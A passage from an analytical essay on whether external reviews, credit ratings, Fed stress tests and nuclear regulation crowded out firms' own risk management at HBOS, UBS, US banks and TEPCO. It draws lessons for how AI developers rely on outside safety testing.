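| December 2004 | FSA removes the extra capital and says it will rely on HBOS's own teams | Moore leaves |
| January 2005 | FSA delays its approval of Dawson | Dawson becomes risk director |
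| March 2005 | KPMG presents preliminary findings; FSA approves Dawson | Smith warns the FSA that managers give risk management little weight |
| May 2005 | FSA considers Moore's case closed | Smith is still in post |
| Late 2005 | FSA continues monthly meetings | Smith leaves |

Outsiders kept giving assurances about the bank's expertise while people with that expertise were leaving. Supervisors noticed Smith's departure and told Crosby it could seriously weaken Group Risk. They had noted that she might be negative because she had wanted Dawson's job, and they did little to investigate what she had told them.

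KPMG examined one man's dismissal and one woman's suitability. It did not examine whether Group Risk could stop a bad loan, yet its report helped the FSA to approve the person who would be responsible for that. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the FSA had relied too much on reassurance from third parties whose interests differed from its own. An AI developer could similarly use an outside result to support a claim that the test did not examine, for example by citing a reassuring AISI test of a model's biological knowledge to argue that its safety team had enough staff.

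### Risk staff who couldn't stop a loan

Dawson said she had influence but not authority, and that Group Risk could not veto any decision. After the divisions had made loans, Group Risk examined a sample, but only to check whether lenders had followed the approval process. Internal audit did not assess whether the loans were good either, because it thought Group Risk or the lending business had the expertise to do that. So each central team left the judgment to somebody else, and in practice the heads of the two divisions with the largest loan losses approved each other's large loans. When lending to an industry reached its limit, the credit committee typically raised the limit.

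Power (2009), in *The risk management of nothing*, argued that banks' risk management had come to follow the "logic of the audit trail". Staff documented each risk within their own organisation but didn't confront how risks were connected. Power thought the security this gave was, at worst, an illusion. HBOS fits his description well. Its Corporate division lent to commercial property companies while its Retail division lent to small landlords, so a fall in property prices could hurt both. In May 2006 a central committee asked how much the whole group had lent against property, and several parts of the business could not say.

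Regulatory work also took up much of the risk team's time. Dawson understood from Crosby that her first priorities were the FSA's assessment of the bank, the improvements the FSA had asked for, and preparation for Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital. Basel II let banks use their own risk models if supervisors approved them. A paper to the HBOS board warned that this preparation was diverting attention from front-line corporate lending. The FCA and PRA thought some risk staff had inevitably been distracted from overseeing the business.

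But HBOS could have used a simpler method. It chose the advanced one because senior managers expected competitive benefits, so the distraction came from the bank's ambitions as well as from regulation. The work might also have been useful, since it was partly meant to improve the bank's poor data on its loans. In April 2008, the Corporate division's risk ratings were out of date for 22% of its loans and needed some attention for 60%.

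HBOS also provides evidence of crowding in, because outside pressure led it to do real extra work on risk. Its board had resisted stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn, and the FCA and PRA concluded that HBOS would not have carried them out without pressure from the FSA. In 2007, HBOS wrote its first statement of how much risk the whole group should take, after the FSA had recommended such statements across the industry. But this work had little effect on lending. The statement would not have become part of normal planning until 2009, and HBOS had failed by then.

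Sir David Walker, a senior banker who reviewed the governance of British banks for the government in 2009, tried to give risk staff more power. He wanted large banks to have a board committee for future risks, separate from the audit committee, which dealt mainly with the past. HBOS had no such committee. He also wanted each bank to have a chief risk officer who was independent of the business units and could be removed only with the board's agreement. That protection would probably not have saved Moore, because he ranked a level below such an officer and the non-executive directors who would have had to defend him were among his harshest critics.

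### Credit ratings as a substitute for analysis

While managers and supervisors at HBOS relied on outside reviews of the bank, other banks relied on credit ratings of the assets they bought. A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA the highest grade. In the years before the crisis, banks combined thousands of mortgages into securities, then combined those securities into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. Each CDO had layers, and losses reached the top layer, called super senior, only after wiping out the ones below. The agencies rated the upper layers AAA, and the banks that created the CDOs paid for the ratings.

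UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, explained to its shareholders in April 2008 how it had lost $18.7 billion on the American mortgage market the year before. About two-thirds of the loss came from a single desk that created CDOs and kept many of the super senior layers. Risk staff measured the desk's risk with value at risk, an estimate of likely losses based on past price movements. They used the AAA rating to decide which price history applied. Prices of top-rated securities had hardly moved over the previous five years, so the desk could hold enormous amounts without using much of its risk limit. Staff did not do enough to examine the mortgages behind the rating.

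UBS thus made its own calculation, and managers received a figure from their own risk department. But the calculation relied on the rating agencies' judgment at an early step, where a manager reading the result would not see it. This is a less obvious way of treating an outside judgment as sufficient than citing a certificate. A company can employ many analysts and produce long internal reports that all rest on one outside opinion nobody has checked.

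A month earlier the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of bank supervisors from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland, had compared risk management at eleven large financial firms. The firms that came through 2007 in better shape had been sceptical of ratings on complex securities and developed the expertise to judge the underlying assets themselves. Some tested their valuations by selling a small part of a holding to see what price it fetched. Firms with heavier losses had been more willing to accept ratings, and several went on valuing super senior CDOs at or near their full price as the mortgage market worsened.

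All eleven firms could see the same ratings, so access to an outside opinion did not by itself cause the trouble. It mattered whether a firm kept the ability to disagree with the ratings. But the comparison is weak evidence of cause. Supervisors made it after they knew which firms had lost money, the sample was small, and the better firms also differed in how well their senior managers shared information. Firms with good analysts may simply have been better managed overall.

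Regulation had also given banks a financial reason to trust ratings. Under the simpler method in Basel II, a bank had to hold capital equal to 8% of its assets after weighting them for risk. An AAA mortgage security had a weight of 20%, so $100 of it required $1.60 of capital (8% × 20% × $100). A loan of the same size to an unrated company had a weight of 100% and required $8. A bank that accepted the rating could therefore hold five times as much of the security as of such loans for the same capital. A bank whose own research found the security dangerous saved money only if it acted on that finding.

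After the crisis, governments tried to stop rules from rewarding this reliance. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, published principles intended to end "mechanistic" reliance on ratings. The board said regulators should remove ratings from their rules wherever they could find a suitable alternative, and banks should be able to make their own credit assessments. It expected large banks to assess the risk of everything they held. Smaller banks might lack the staff for that, but the board still expected them to disclose how they assessed credit and not to follow ratings automatically.

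In the United States, Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further. It required every federal agency to identify where its regulations relied on credit ratings and replace the ratings with another standard. The regulator of national banks had used ratings to define which securities were safe enough for a bank to buy. From 2013, a bank instead had to determine for itself that the issuer had adequate capacity to repay over the life of the investment. It could still consult a rating but could no longer cite one as sufficient evidence.

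The remedy let the rating agencies keep operating but reduced the legal force of their ratings. A similar remedy for AI would allow outside tests, but a developer could not satisfy a safety rule with a good score alone. The developer would have to explain why it believed the model was safe, using the score as part of the explanation. This works only if the developer has people who can judge the risk themselves. Otherwise, it will probably still rely on the outside score and write a longer justification for doing so.

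### Whether pay and profit explain it better

A simpler account of both HBOS and UBS is that their managers wanted to make money, and that compliance and ratings only gave them cover. HBOS's leaders had announced "aggressive growth" as a common aim when the bank was formed, three years before PwC's review. The bank judged its executives by ten qualities, which included pace and "heroic optimism" but not attention to risk. The Corporate division paid its risk staff partly on the division's results and encouraged its lenders to concentrate on revenue. Peter Cummings, who ran the division, chaired its credit risk committee but attended only nine of its 34 meetings from the start of 2006.

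UBS based bonuses largely on revenue, with little adjustment for the risk taken to earn it. Super senior CDOs paid slightly more than UBS charged its traders to borrow, so holding vast amounts of them looked profitable as long as nothing went wrong. Traders therefore had a motive to accept the AAA rating even if they doubted it.

Profit explains why these banks took the risks, but it doesn't fully explain why the people who were supposed to restrain them did not. The FSA earned no bonuses from HBOS's lending, yet it relied on outside reviews when it removed the extra capital requirement and approved Dawson. HBOS's board was told that the risk system had passed PwC's inspection, and KPMG told the FSA that the bank's governance was good. The choice of a cheaper risk director suggests that these assurances affected at least one decision, and did not just excuse what the bank would have done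 anyway.

The outside reviews still weren't mostly to blame. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the supervisor's priorities had reinforced the managers' misplaced priorities, but that the bank's board was ultimately responsible. That seems about right. The bank used favourable reviews to save money and reassure its critics, but it was determined to grow and would probably have grown too fast without the reviews.

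Evidence from a larger group of banks supports the view that a firm's own risk staff matter. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied about seventy of the largest American bank holding companies, using data from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. Its components included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the directors overseeing risk had financial experience, and how often those directors met.

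Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower exposure to extreme losses in the next. The relationship remained when Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size, governance and executives' pay, which suggests that pay doesn't explain everything. But a chief executive who becomes more cautious may both promote the risk officer and make safer loans, and the promotion would then seem to reduce risk more than it did.

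The same federal supervisors oversaw all these companies, so the presence of outside supervision can't account for the differences between them. Supervision evidently left plenty of room for a strong risk function. The study cannot show whether risk functions would on average have been stronger or weaker with less supervision, because every bank in it had a supervisor.

An index of this kind can also overstate the power of a risk director who has high status. HBOS's risk director, Dawson, reported to the chief executive and sat on the executive committee, which would have looked fairly strong on paper. But she had no veto, and she said nobody invited her team to the meetings where the chief executive questioned the divisions' plans.

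## US bank stress tests and banks' own risk models

HBOS ran stress tests because its supervisor pressed it to, but in the United States the supervisor runs tests too. Since 2009 the Federal Reserve, the central bank that also supervises the country's largest banking companies, has estimated their losses with its own models. A law passed in 2010 required the banks to run their own tests as well. This is the closest parallel in finance to AISI's testing alongside developers.

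In the first test, during the financial crisis, the Fed estimated how much each of 19 companies would lose if the recession deepened, and it published the results for each. Publishing them seems to have calmed the markets, although many analysts had warned that it would frighten them. Testing resumed in 2011 and now covers banking companies with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026).

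### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

The Fed starts with a scenario, an imaginary recession. In 2014 each scenario gave values for 28 economic variables over nine quarters. Kohn and Liang (2019) explain in *Understanding the Effects of the U.S. Stress Tests* that unemployment in the harshest scenario had to reach at least 10%, so the imagined rise was steeper when the actual economy was doing well.

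Next, Fed staff run data on each bank's loans and investments through the Fed's models to project the bank's income and losses. The projections show how low the bank's capital would fall as a share of its risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank starts with a capital ratio of 12%. The Fed projects net losses that would lower the ratio by 3 percentage points, and the bank plans dividends that would lower it by another 1. Under the rules in force since 2020, these 4 points make up the stress capital buffer. The Fed adds the buffer to a basic minimum of 4.5%, so the bank must hold at least 8.5%, before any other surcharges. A bank that falls short faces limits on payments to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reported.

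Before 2020 each large bank sent the Fed a plan for its dividends and share purchases, and the Fed could object if the plan would leave too little capital in the recession. It could also object because the planning was poor. In the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), officials judged how a bank identified its risks, modelled its losses and decided what it could afford to pay out. A bank with enough capital could therefore fail, and fail publicly. Citigroup did in March 2014. The reason was weaknesses in its internal processes that had no direct connection with its projected losses, according to Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*

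Under the 2010 law, banks also ran the Fed's scenarios through their own models and published the projected losses. Each year they ran a second test with their own scenarios. But the Fed relied on its own loss figures when it decided whether a bank had enough capital.

### Why a bank would study the Fed's model

A bank's managers may want to know both how much the bank would lose in a recession and how much the Fed's model will project it to lose, but only the projection changes how much capital the bank must hold. If the bank discovers that some of its loans are riskier than the Fed assumes, its requirement stays the same, but if it can show that the Fed was too harsh, it may save money.

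In 2025, for example, Morgan Stanley asked the Fed to reconsider its capital buffer. The Fed agreed that the estimated losses on one group of loans were too conservative and cut the buffer from 5.1% to 4.3%, as American Banker reported in *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*. The cut frees $800 million of capital for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. A bank has to know its loans well to prepare such a request, so the system does reward some analysis, though no bank would ask the Fed to raise its buffer.

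Fed officials saw this problem early. In 2011 William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, said that a supervisor who told banks in detail how to run the test would be like a parent showing a child how to solve each homework problem. Two years later Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks imitate the Fed's methods and stop investing in models that fit their own risks. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* cites both remarks and describes the banks' parallel tests and the Fed's secrecy as two defences against the problem.

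When the Federal Reserve (2019) decided how much of its models to publish, it explained why it kept some details secret. If banks could see every detail, they might change their business to get better results without becoming any safer. They might also all buy the assets that did well in the model, so that a single shock would hurt all of them. And they might use models like the Fed's "rather than build their own capacity to identify, measure, and manage risk", and could then miss risks specific to their own business.

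The last of these reasons describes crowding out almost exactly, but the Fed was only predicting it. A commenter on the Fed's plan offered the nearest thing to a precedent, citing a study of an earlier stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government had to take over in 2008. According to the study, their regulator had made the test ineffective by publishing its whole model.

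The Fed settled on partial disclosure. It published important equations, projected loss rates for groups of similar loans, and portfolios of hypothetical loans with the losses its models projected for them. The Federal Reserve (2019) explained that one aim was to let a bank compare the losses from its own models with the Fed's. This comparison is useful only to a bank that still has serious models of its own.

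### How predictable the results became

Glasserman and Tangirala compared the Fed's published projections for the 18 companies that took part every year from 2012 to 2014. The correlation for projected dollar losses by bank and type of loan was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014, where 1 would mean that one year's projected losses predicted the next year's perfectly.

Those figures exaggerate how predictable the test was, because a bank with a big credit card business will have large projected card losses every year. Loss rates, which divide losses by the amount lent, are a fairer measure.

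| Correlation between projected loss rates | 2012 and 2013 | 2013 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Second mortgages and similar loans | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Business loans | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Other consumer loans | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Other loans | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| All types together | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| All types, without one outlier | 0.84 | 0.90 |

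Loss rates became easier to predict for every type of loan, though some remained difficult. The outlier was Goldman Sachs's small portfolio of business loans, on which the Fed projected losses of 49.8% in 2013.

The Fed's two stress scenarios for 2014 also gave oddly similar results, as if they were in effect the same recession at two levels of severity. Each scenario contained 252 numbers (28 variables over nine quarters), so the two could easily have hurt different kinds of loan. But for almost every bank, plotting the loss rate on each type of loan in one scenario against its loss rate in the other gives a nearly straight line. Bank of America's loss rates were roughly a quarter higher in the harsher scenario for all seven types of loan.

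Some of this predictability is harmless, because banks' loans change slowly and the Fed had less reason to alter its models as they matured. But Glasserman and Tangirala worried that banks would adapt to one particular test and create new risks that were harder to detect. Real shocks are less repetitive, so the two researchers suggested using more scenarios and making them more varied.

This evidence concerns only the Fed's projections. It shows that a bank could increasingly guess its result, but the correlations would look the same if every bank had ignored the Fed's methods and kept working on its own. To look for copying, researchers need to compare each bank's projections with the Fed's for the same scenario. Hirtle, Kovner and McKay, of the New York Fed, made that comparison in 2014 under the title *Becoming More Alike?*

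Even if the two sets of projections converge, it is hard to know why. Banks may be imitating the Fed, the Fed may be learning from the banks, or both may be correcting their mistakes. A better test would look at times when the Fed changed a model for reasons unrelated to a particular bank's loans. If that bank's own projections then moved in the same direction, the bank was probably following the Fed.

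### What the planning review changed

Kohn and Liang, both former senior Fed officials, asked whether the tests had improved banks' risk management and answered "Yes, absolutely". They gave much of the credit to the public review of banks' planning. In 14 interviews, they spoke to 17 people, including supervisors, bankers and consultants, who all thought the stress tests and the planning review had greatly improved banks' work.

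According to these people, banks were paying much more attention to rare but severe loan losses and had become far better at modelling how those losses would affect their capital. Banks now looked at risk across the whole company, whereas before they had mostly looked at one division at a time, as HBOS did when it could not add up its own property lending. Senior managers and directors were also more involved in planning for future losses.

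The Fed made its verdicts public to motivate banks to improve their own planning. A bank that failed could not pay shareholders as planned, and the public knew that its poor planning was the reason. It could not fix that planning by guessing the Fed's loss projection.

The evidence is only opinion. Many of those interviewed had worked on the tests, and some were now paid to advise banks on them. Banks had good reason to become more careful after 2008 even without the tests, and regulators introduced other new rules in the same years. Kohn and Liang also warned that no recession had yet shown how the banks would behave. Still, bankers who had gone through an expensive review had reason to call it a waste of time, so their agreement with the supervisors makes the supervisors' view somewhat more credible.

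FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes* reports that Michael Barr, a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury when the tests began, has also credited them with improving how banks measure and manage risk. He was speaking of stress testing as a whole, so his view doesn't help separate the effects of the review of planning from those of the loss projections.

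The two can't be neatly separated. Glasserman and Tangirala point out that banks had to invest heavily in staff and computer systems in their first year of testing. Banks would have needed some of that investment just to supply the Fed with data. The planning review could also have encouraged imitation, because the safest model for a bank may be one that looks familiar to the Fed officials judging it.

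### After the public verdicts ended

In March 2019 the Fed stopped objecting to most banks' plans because of poor planning, and phased out these objections for the rest over the next two years. Its staff still examined banks' planning, but mostly in private, as part of ordinary supervision. Most of the tested banks, those with less than $250 billion in assets, also no longer had to run the parallel tests the law had required.

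If the fear of public failure had been driving the improvements, banks should have cut back their planning teams or let their models go out of date after 2019. Published results can't show whether they did, because the figures come from the Fed's models. In the 2025 test, capital fell by only 1.8 percentage points in the severe scenario, down from 2.8 the year before, and no bank failed. A bank could lose most of the people who understood its risks and still do well, provided its loans looked safe in the Fed's models.

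Researchers would need to know how many people each bank had working on its own models and how often they found a risk the Fed had missed. The pandemic began within a year of the change, so even these numbers would be hard to interpret.

Ten years after the first test, Feldberg and Metrick argued in *Stress Tests and Policy* that outside a crisis, supervisors should emphasise banks' risk-management practices and be wary of forcing rapid changes in any one bank's capital. The Fed instead stopped publicly judging those practices and kept the capital requirement that depends on its loss projections.

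### Publishing the models

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to disclose details of its stress test models that it had withheld in 2019. It published the models' equations, variables and coefficients and asked for comments. The board approved the proposal by six votes to one, with Barr dissenting, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued on grounds of fairness that the Fed should not set capital requirements in a way that is "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny", according to RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025). She complained that results had varied unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. Publishing the models may also improve them, because outsiders can find errors. The Fed accepted this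 even in 2019, when it chose to keep some details secret.

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that the stress test would become an "ossified exercise" that would give "illusory comfort". He expected banks to game the models and move into riskier assets, and the industry to press for changes that lowered its capital requirements. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, he also thought publishing the models would weaken banks' independent risk management and encourage a model monoculture.

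Glasserman and Tangirala's results weaken Barr's case a little. Banks could largely predict their losses while the models were still secret, so secrecy protected the tests less than its defenders hoped. But a bank can estimate only roughly from last year's result how much the Fed will expect it to lose. The models' coefficients are much more useful for gaming the test, because a bank can use them to work out which loans to sell and which to buy to get a better result.

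The Fed froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), Barr called this an example of the stagnation he had predicted. The Fed still ran the test in June 2026, but the results did not change the buffers.

Barr proposed separating the test from binding capital requirements altogether. Banks would then have less reason to game it and the Fed would have more freedom to surprise them, but a bad result would also matter less. In the earlier model of a firm's effort, a firm searches less when being caught would hurt it less. A bad result could still hurt banks if the Fed published the results and followed up on them, as it once did with their planning.

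The board adopted the changes on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will ask for comments each year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. It expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with little change in the total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*). In December, banking trade groups dropped a lawsuit against the stress tests (Hill 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The first test under the new rules is due in 2027, so nobody yet knows what banks will do with their own models.

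### Testing a model or testing a developer's judgment

Government tests of AI mostly resemble the Fed's loss projections. An institute measures what a model can do, and the developer gains if it can predict or influence the score. A developer can influence the score more than a bank can, because it may be able to train the model on the test questions. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent that, and the American security agencies have classified their hacking benchmark.

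METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were closer to the Fed's planning review. METR asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusions, and a developer can't answer that by copying the tester's method. US banks' experience gives some reason to expect such reviews to strengthen a firm's own work. The evidence that measuring the result weakens that work is less direct, because the argument that banks would copy the tester's method rests mainly on incentives and on what officials feared.

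The Fed also had powers in the planning review that METR lacked in its reviews. It could block a bank's payments to shareholders, and it could publish its verdict without the bank's consent, whereas METR needed Anthropic's consent to publish in 2026.

Copying the external tester's methods would probably do more harm in AI than in banking. The Fed can build its models from long records of how borrowers behaved in past recessions, so a bank that copies them at least gets a reasonable estimate for ordinary loans. AI testers have no such record of catastrophes. If developers replaced their own tests with AISI's, they would all be relying on a young science to decide which risks to test for.

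## TEPCO before Fukushima: the legal minimum as the target

Nuclear engineers also have few past disasters to learn from when they plan for the worst tsunami. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast, had about 400 years of tsunami history. Yet designers of nuclear plants generally take into account any danger they expect at least once in a million years.

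On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed destroyed most of its backup power. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. Three years earlier TEPCO had calculated that a tsunami of about this height was possible. It had asked outside experts to review the assumptions, but they had not finished when the tsunami struck.

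### Tsunami estimates from 1966 to 2011

When TEPCO applied to build the plant in 1966, it planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The design already met official guidance issued in 1970, which called for protection against the worst conditions predicted from past records. The table is based on TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) and *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

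| Date | Estimate or warning | Height | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest tsunami on record nearby | 3.1 m | Designed the plant for it |
| February 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers publishes a standard method | 5.4–5.7 m | Raised pumps and, by its own account, made buildings watertight |
| July 2002 | Government earthquake researchers say a great earthquake could happen off Fukushima | Not calculated | Left the question to the society's further research |
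| 2006 | TEPCO trainee studies floods above the expected height | Several | Did not seriously consider the suggested protections |
| March–July 2008 | TEPCO tries out the government researchers' view | Up to 15.7 m | Estimated the cost of a sea wall |
| 2009 | Society's method, with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised pump motors |
| June 2009 | TEPCO still doubts its 2008 result | – | Asked the society to review the assumptions |
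| August 2010 | TEPCO's tsunami co-ordinator worries about delay | – | Set up a working group |
| 11 March 2011 | The tsunami arrives | 14–15 m | – |

The 2008 and 2009 estimates differ so much because of one assumption about where a tsunami could start. The society's method assumed that no earthquake would start one in the stretch of ocean trench off Fukushima, because none was on record there. The government's researchers thought one could start anywhere along the trench. For its 2008 calculation, TEPCO took a model of a nineteenth-century earthquake further north and moved it to the trench off Fukushima.

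A sea wall against such a wave would have cost tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars. TEPCO concluded that it could not verify the calculation, and in June 2009 it referred the matter to the society. According to the IAEA, TEPCO took no temporary precautions while it waited, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, did not require any.

TEPCO had some reason to wait for a better estimate. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima was credible, and TEPCO's calculation assumed a much smaller one, so its tsunami estimate of 15.7 metres was partly right by luck. Doing nothing in the meantime was harder to justify. TEPCO later accepted that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing spare power supplies might have prevented the worst of the accident, and neither required knowing the exact height of the wave.

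### Approval as the measure of safety

TEPCO's first report on the accident, in June 2012, drew severe criticism for being self-justifying. Its reform plan of March 2013 was much harsher on the company. One of the causes it listed was that "satisfying laws, standards and guidelines was considered to be sufficient". The nuclear division had to answer so many instructions from the regulator that people there tended to think answering them was enough.

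In 2001 the Maanshan nuclear plant in Taiwan lost its outside power, and its emergency generators failed to start. Japanese regulators told TEPCO to check whether the same could happen at its own plants. TEPCO replied that it inspected and maintained its equipment properly, so such an accident was very unlikely and its staff could deal with one early. The regulators accepted this answer, and TEPCO closed its inquiry. TEPCO had looked at why Maanshan lost power, but not at what a plant would need after losing it.

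TEPCO also overlooked dangers that Japanese regulators had not asked about. After the September 11 attacks, the American regulator ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing a large part of a site to fire or explosion. TEPCO employees who visited American plants did not notice the new measures, and others missed the significance of published reports that mentioned them. According to the reform plan, the company had been satisfied with responding to its own regulator's requests. During the accident, workers at Fukushima improvised with fire engines and batteries, much as American plants had prepared to do.

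Managers also wanted outside approval because they thought it would help with the public. They considered an in-house calculation too weak a basis for action, and they thought people would understand an announcement better if it used an academic society's method. The society's approval could add authority to TEPCO's estimate, but the plant stayed unprotected while TEPCO waited for it.

TEPCO's target was in fact higher than the legal minimum. The IAEA found that Japan had no rule requiring companies to reassess their plants' exposure to tsunamis over time, and TEPCO had done so several times anyway. But it considered it enough to follow the method that the industry and its regulator accepted. It altered the plant in 2002 and 2009, when that method gave a higher tsunami estimate, but not when its own study gave a much higher one. Cost may explain part of the difference, since raising a pump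 motor is far cheaper than building a sea wall, but it doesn't explain why TEPCO didn't take the cheaper precautions either.

### How a minimum becomes a ceiling

TEPCO explained that its design staff assumed admitting a need for tsunami protection would mean saying the existing plant was unsafe. They expected local communities and regulators to then demand excessive measures. People in the company also feared that new safety measures could lead to a long shutdown or help opponents who were asking a court to cancel a plant's permit.

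Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can waterproof its battery rooms for 1 billion yen. For years it has told the public that its plant is safe because the plant meets the standard. If the work starts, somebody may ask how the plant could have been safe without it, and managers see a 10% chance that the argument ends in a shutdown costing 100 billion yen. The company's past assurances therefore raise the expected cost of the work from 1 billion to 11 billion yen, and a precaution worth 5 billion yen to the company no longer looks worthwhile.

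The problem would remain even if the regulator ordered a change, because a stricter rule also implies that the old one was inadequate. The Federation of Electric Power Companies, TEPCO's industry association, strongly opposed a government plan to make precautions against severe accidents compulsory. It feared the effect on lawsuits as well as the expense. A company in this position has reason to do no more than the standard requires and to oppose a stricter one.

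The fear also made partial protection look useless. TEPCO assumed that only complete containment of a tsunami would satisfy communities and regulators. It therefore focused on walls to keep all the water out and gave little attention to keeping a flooded plant supplied with power.

TEPCO could behave as though the legal standard were beyond question even if everyone there, including the engineers, privately doubted that it was good enough. This makes the problem harder to correct than overconfidence, because better information about the danger may only make people more afraid to acknowledge it.

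An AI developer that has publicly declared a model to be below a danger threshold could face the same difficulty when one of its researchers proposes another safeguard. It would have less to lose if it had claimed only that particular tests found nothing dangerous. AISI's refusal to call any system safe is also useful because it doesn't give developers a safety claim to defend. TEPCO came to a similar view after the accident and adopted the principle that there is no absolute safety in nuclear power.

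The reform plan is TEPCO's account of itself, written when the company badly needed to regain public trust. Blaming a culture is also easier than naming the people who made a decision. But TEPCO admits in the plan that better preparation might have prevented the accident, which was awkward while former executives faced possible prosecution. That makes the plan more believable than the 2012 report.

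### A regulator that the industry helped to weaken

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission, which reported in 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed, among other things, a culture of "reflexive obedience", according to TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*. It also found that the power companies had captured their regulator, which was meant to protect the public but had come to serve the industry.

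If strict regulation makes managers complacent, a government might get more care from them by regulating less. But if managers keep the regulator weak and then cite its approval, regulating less would make things worse.

Most of the evidence from Fukushima supports the second account. The IAEA found that several Japanese bodies shared responsibility for regulation, that it was not fully clear which of them could issue binding orders quickly, and that a rigid inspection programme made new problems hard to spot. NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report* summarised the agency's findings that plant operators assumed their reactors were so safe that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable", and that neither regulators nor the government challenged them. After September 11, the US regulator gave a direct order, and plants there prepared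 for the loss of power and cooling that TEPCO had not prepared for.

There is still some evidence that TEPCO relied on the regulator. It wrote that it had depended too much on the authorities' judgment and lacked the skill and the will to find problems by itself. The company could have trusted rules that it had helped to keep weak, because the executives who dealt with the government and the engineers who designed pumps were mostly different people, and the engineers may not have known how the rules had come about.

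People can rely on a regulator even when it isn't strict. In the earlier model of a firm's choice, the most flaws escaped when the outside tester was poor but the firm believed the tester was good. TEPCO's engineers may have made the same mistake about their regulator. But a captured regulator also means milder consequences for being caught, which lowers effort even if no one overestimates the regulator.

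AI developers also have some influence over their testers, since they mostly decide when to invite them. That doesn't mean the testers are captured, but if a developer does less to manage risk because outsiders have found nothing, somebody should ask how much the developer decided what the outsiders could look for.

After the accident, a new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the old agency in September 2012, and its 2013 rules required companies to re-evaluate their exposure to earthquakes and other external events. TEPCO also planned an internal oversight office that would use outside experts, judge how executives ran the nuclear business and report directly to the board. This resembles the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues proposed for AI developers. TEPCO evidently did not think that a tougher regulator made such an office unnecessary.

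### Whether managers could have foreseen the flood

Japanese courts have mostly judged TEPCO's managers less harshly than TEPCO judged itself. Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens forced a trial of three former executives. The prosecution argued that the men had seen data indicating that a tsunami of more than 10 metres could cut the plant's power and cause a major disaster. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, and the judge said the verdict depended on whether they could have predicted the tsunami. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final in March 2025.

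The executives had argued that the information was unreliable, and TRT World reported that they also said they thought the company's nuclear safety officials had taken appropriate measures. Whatever its merit as a legal defence, this describes a failure to take responsibility within the company. The officials were waiting for a society of engineers to report, while the executives believed the officials had dealt with the problem.

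In 2022, shareholders won a court order requiring four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, about $95 billion at the time. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, ruling that the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

Evacuees have sued both TEPCO and the state. In 2018 the Tokyo District Court held both responsible and said that better precautions could have prevented the disaster. In 2022 the Supreme Court found the state not liable, and other courts have followed that ruling. When the Tokyo High Court reconsidered the 2018 case, it ruled that the plant would have flooded even if the government had ordered a better sea wall based on the estimates of the time (TRT World, *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*). In January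 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more group cases.

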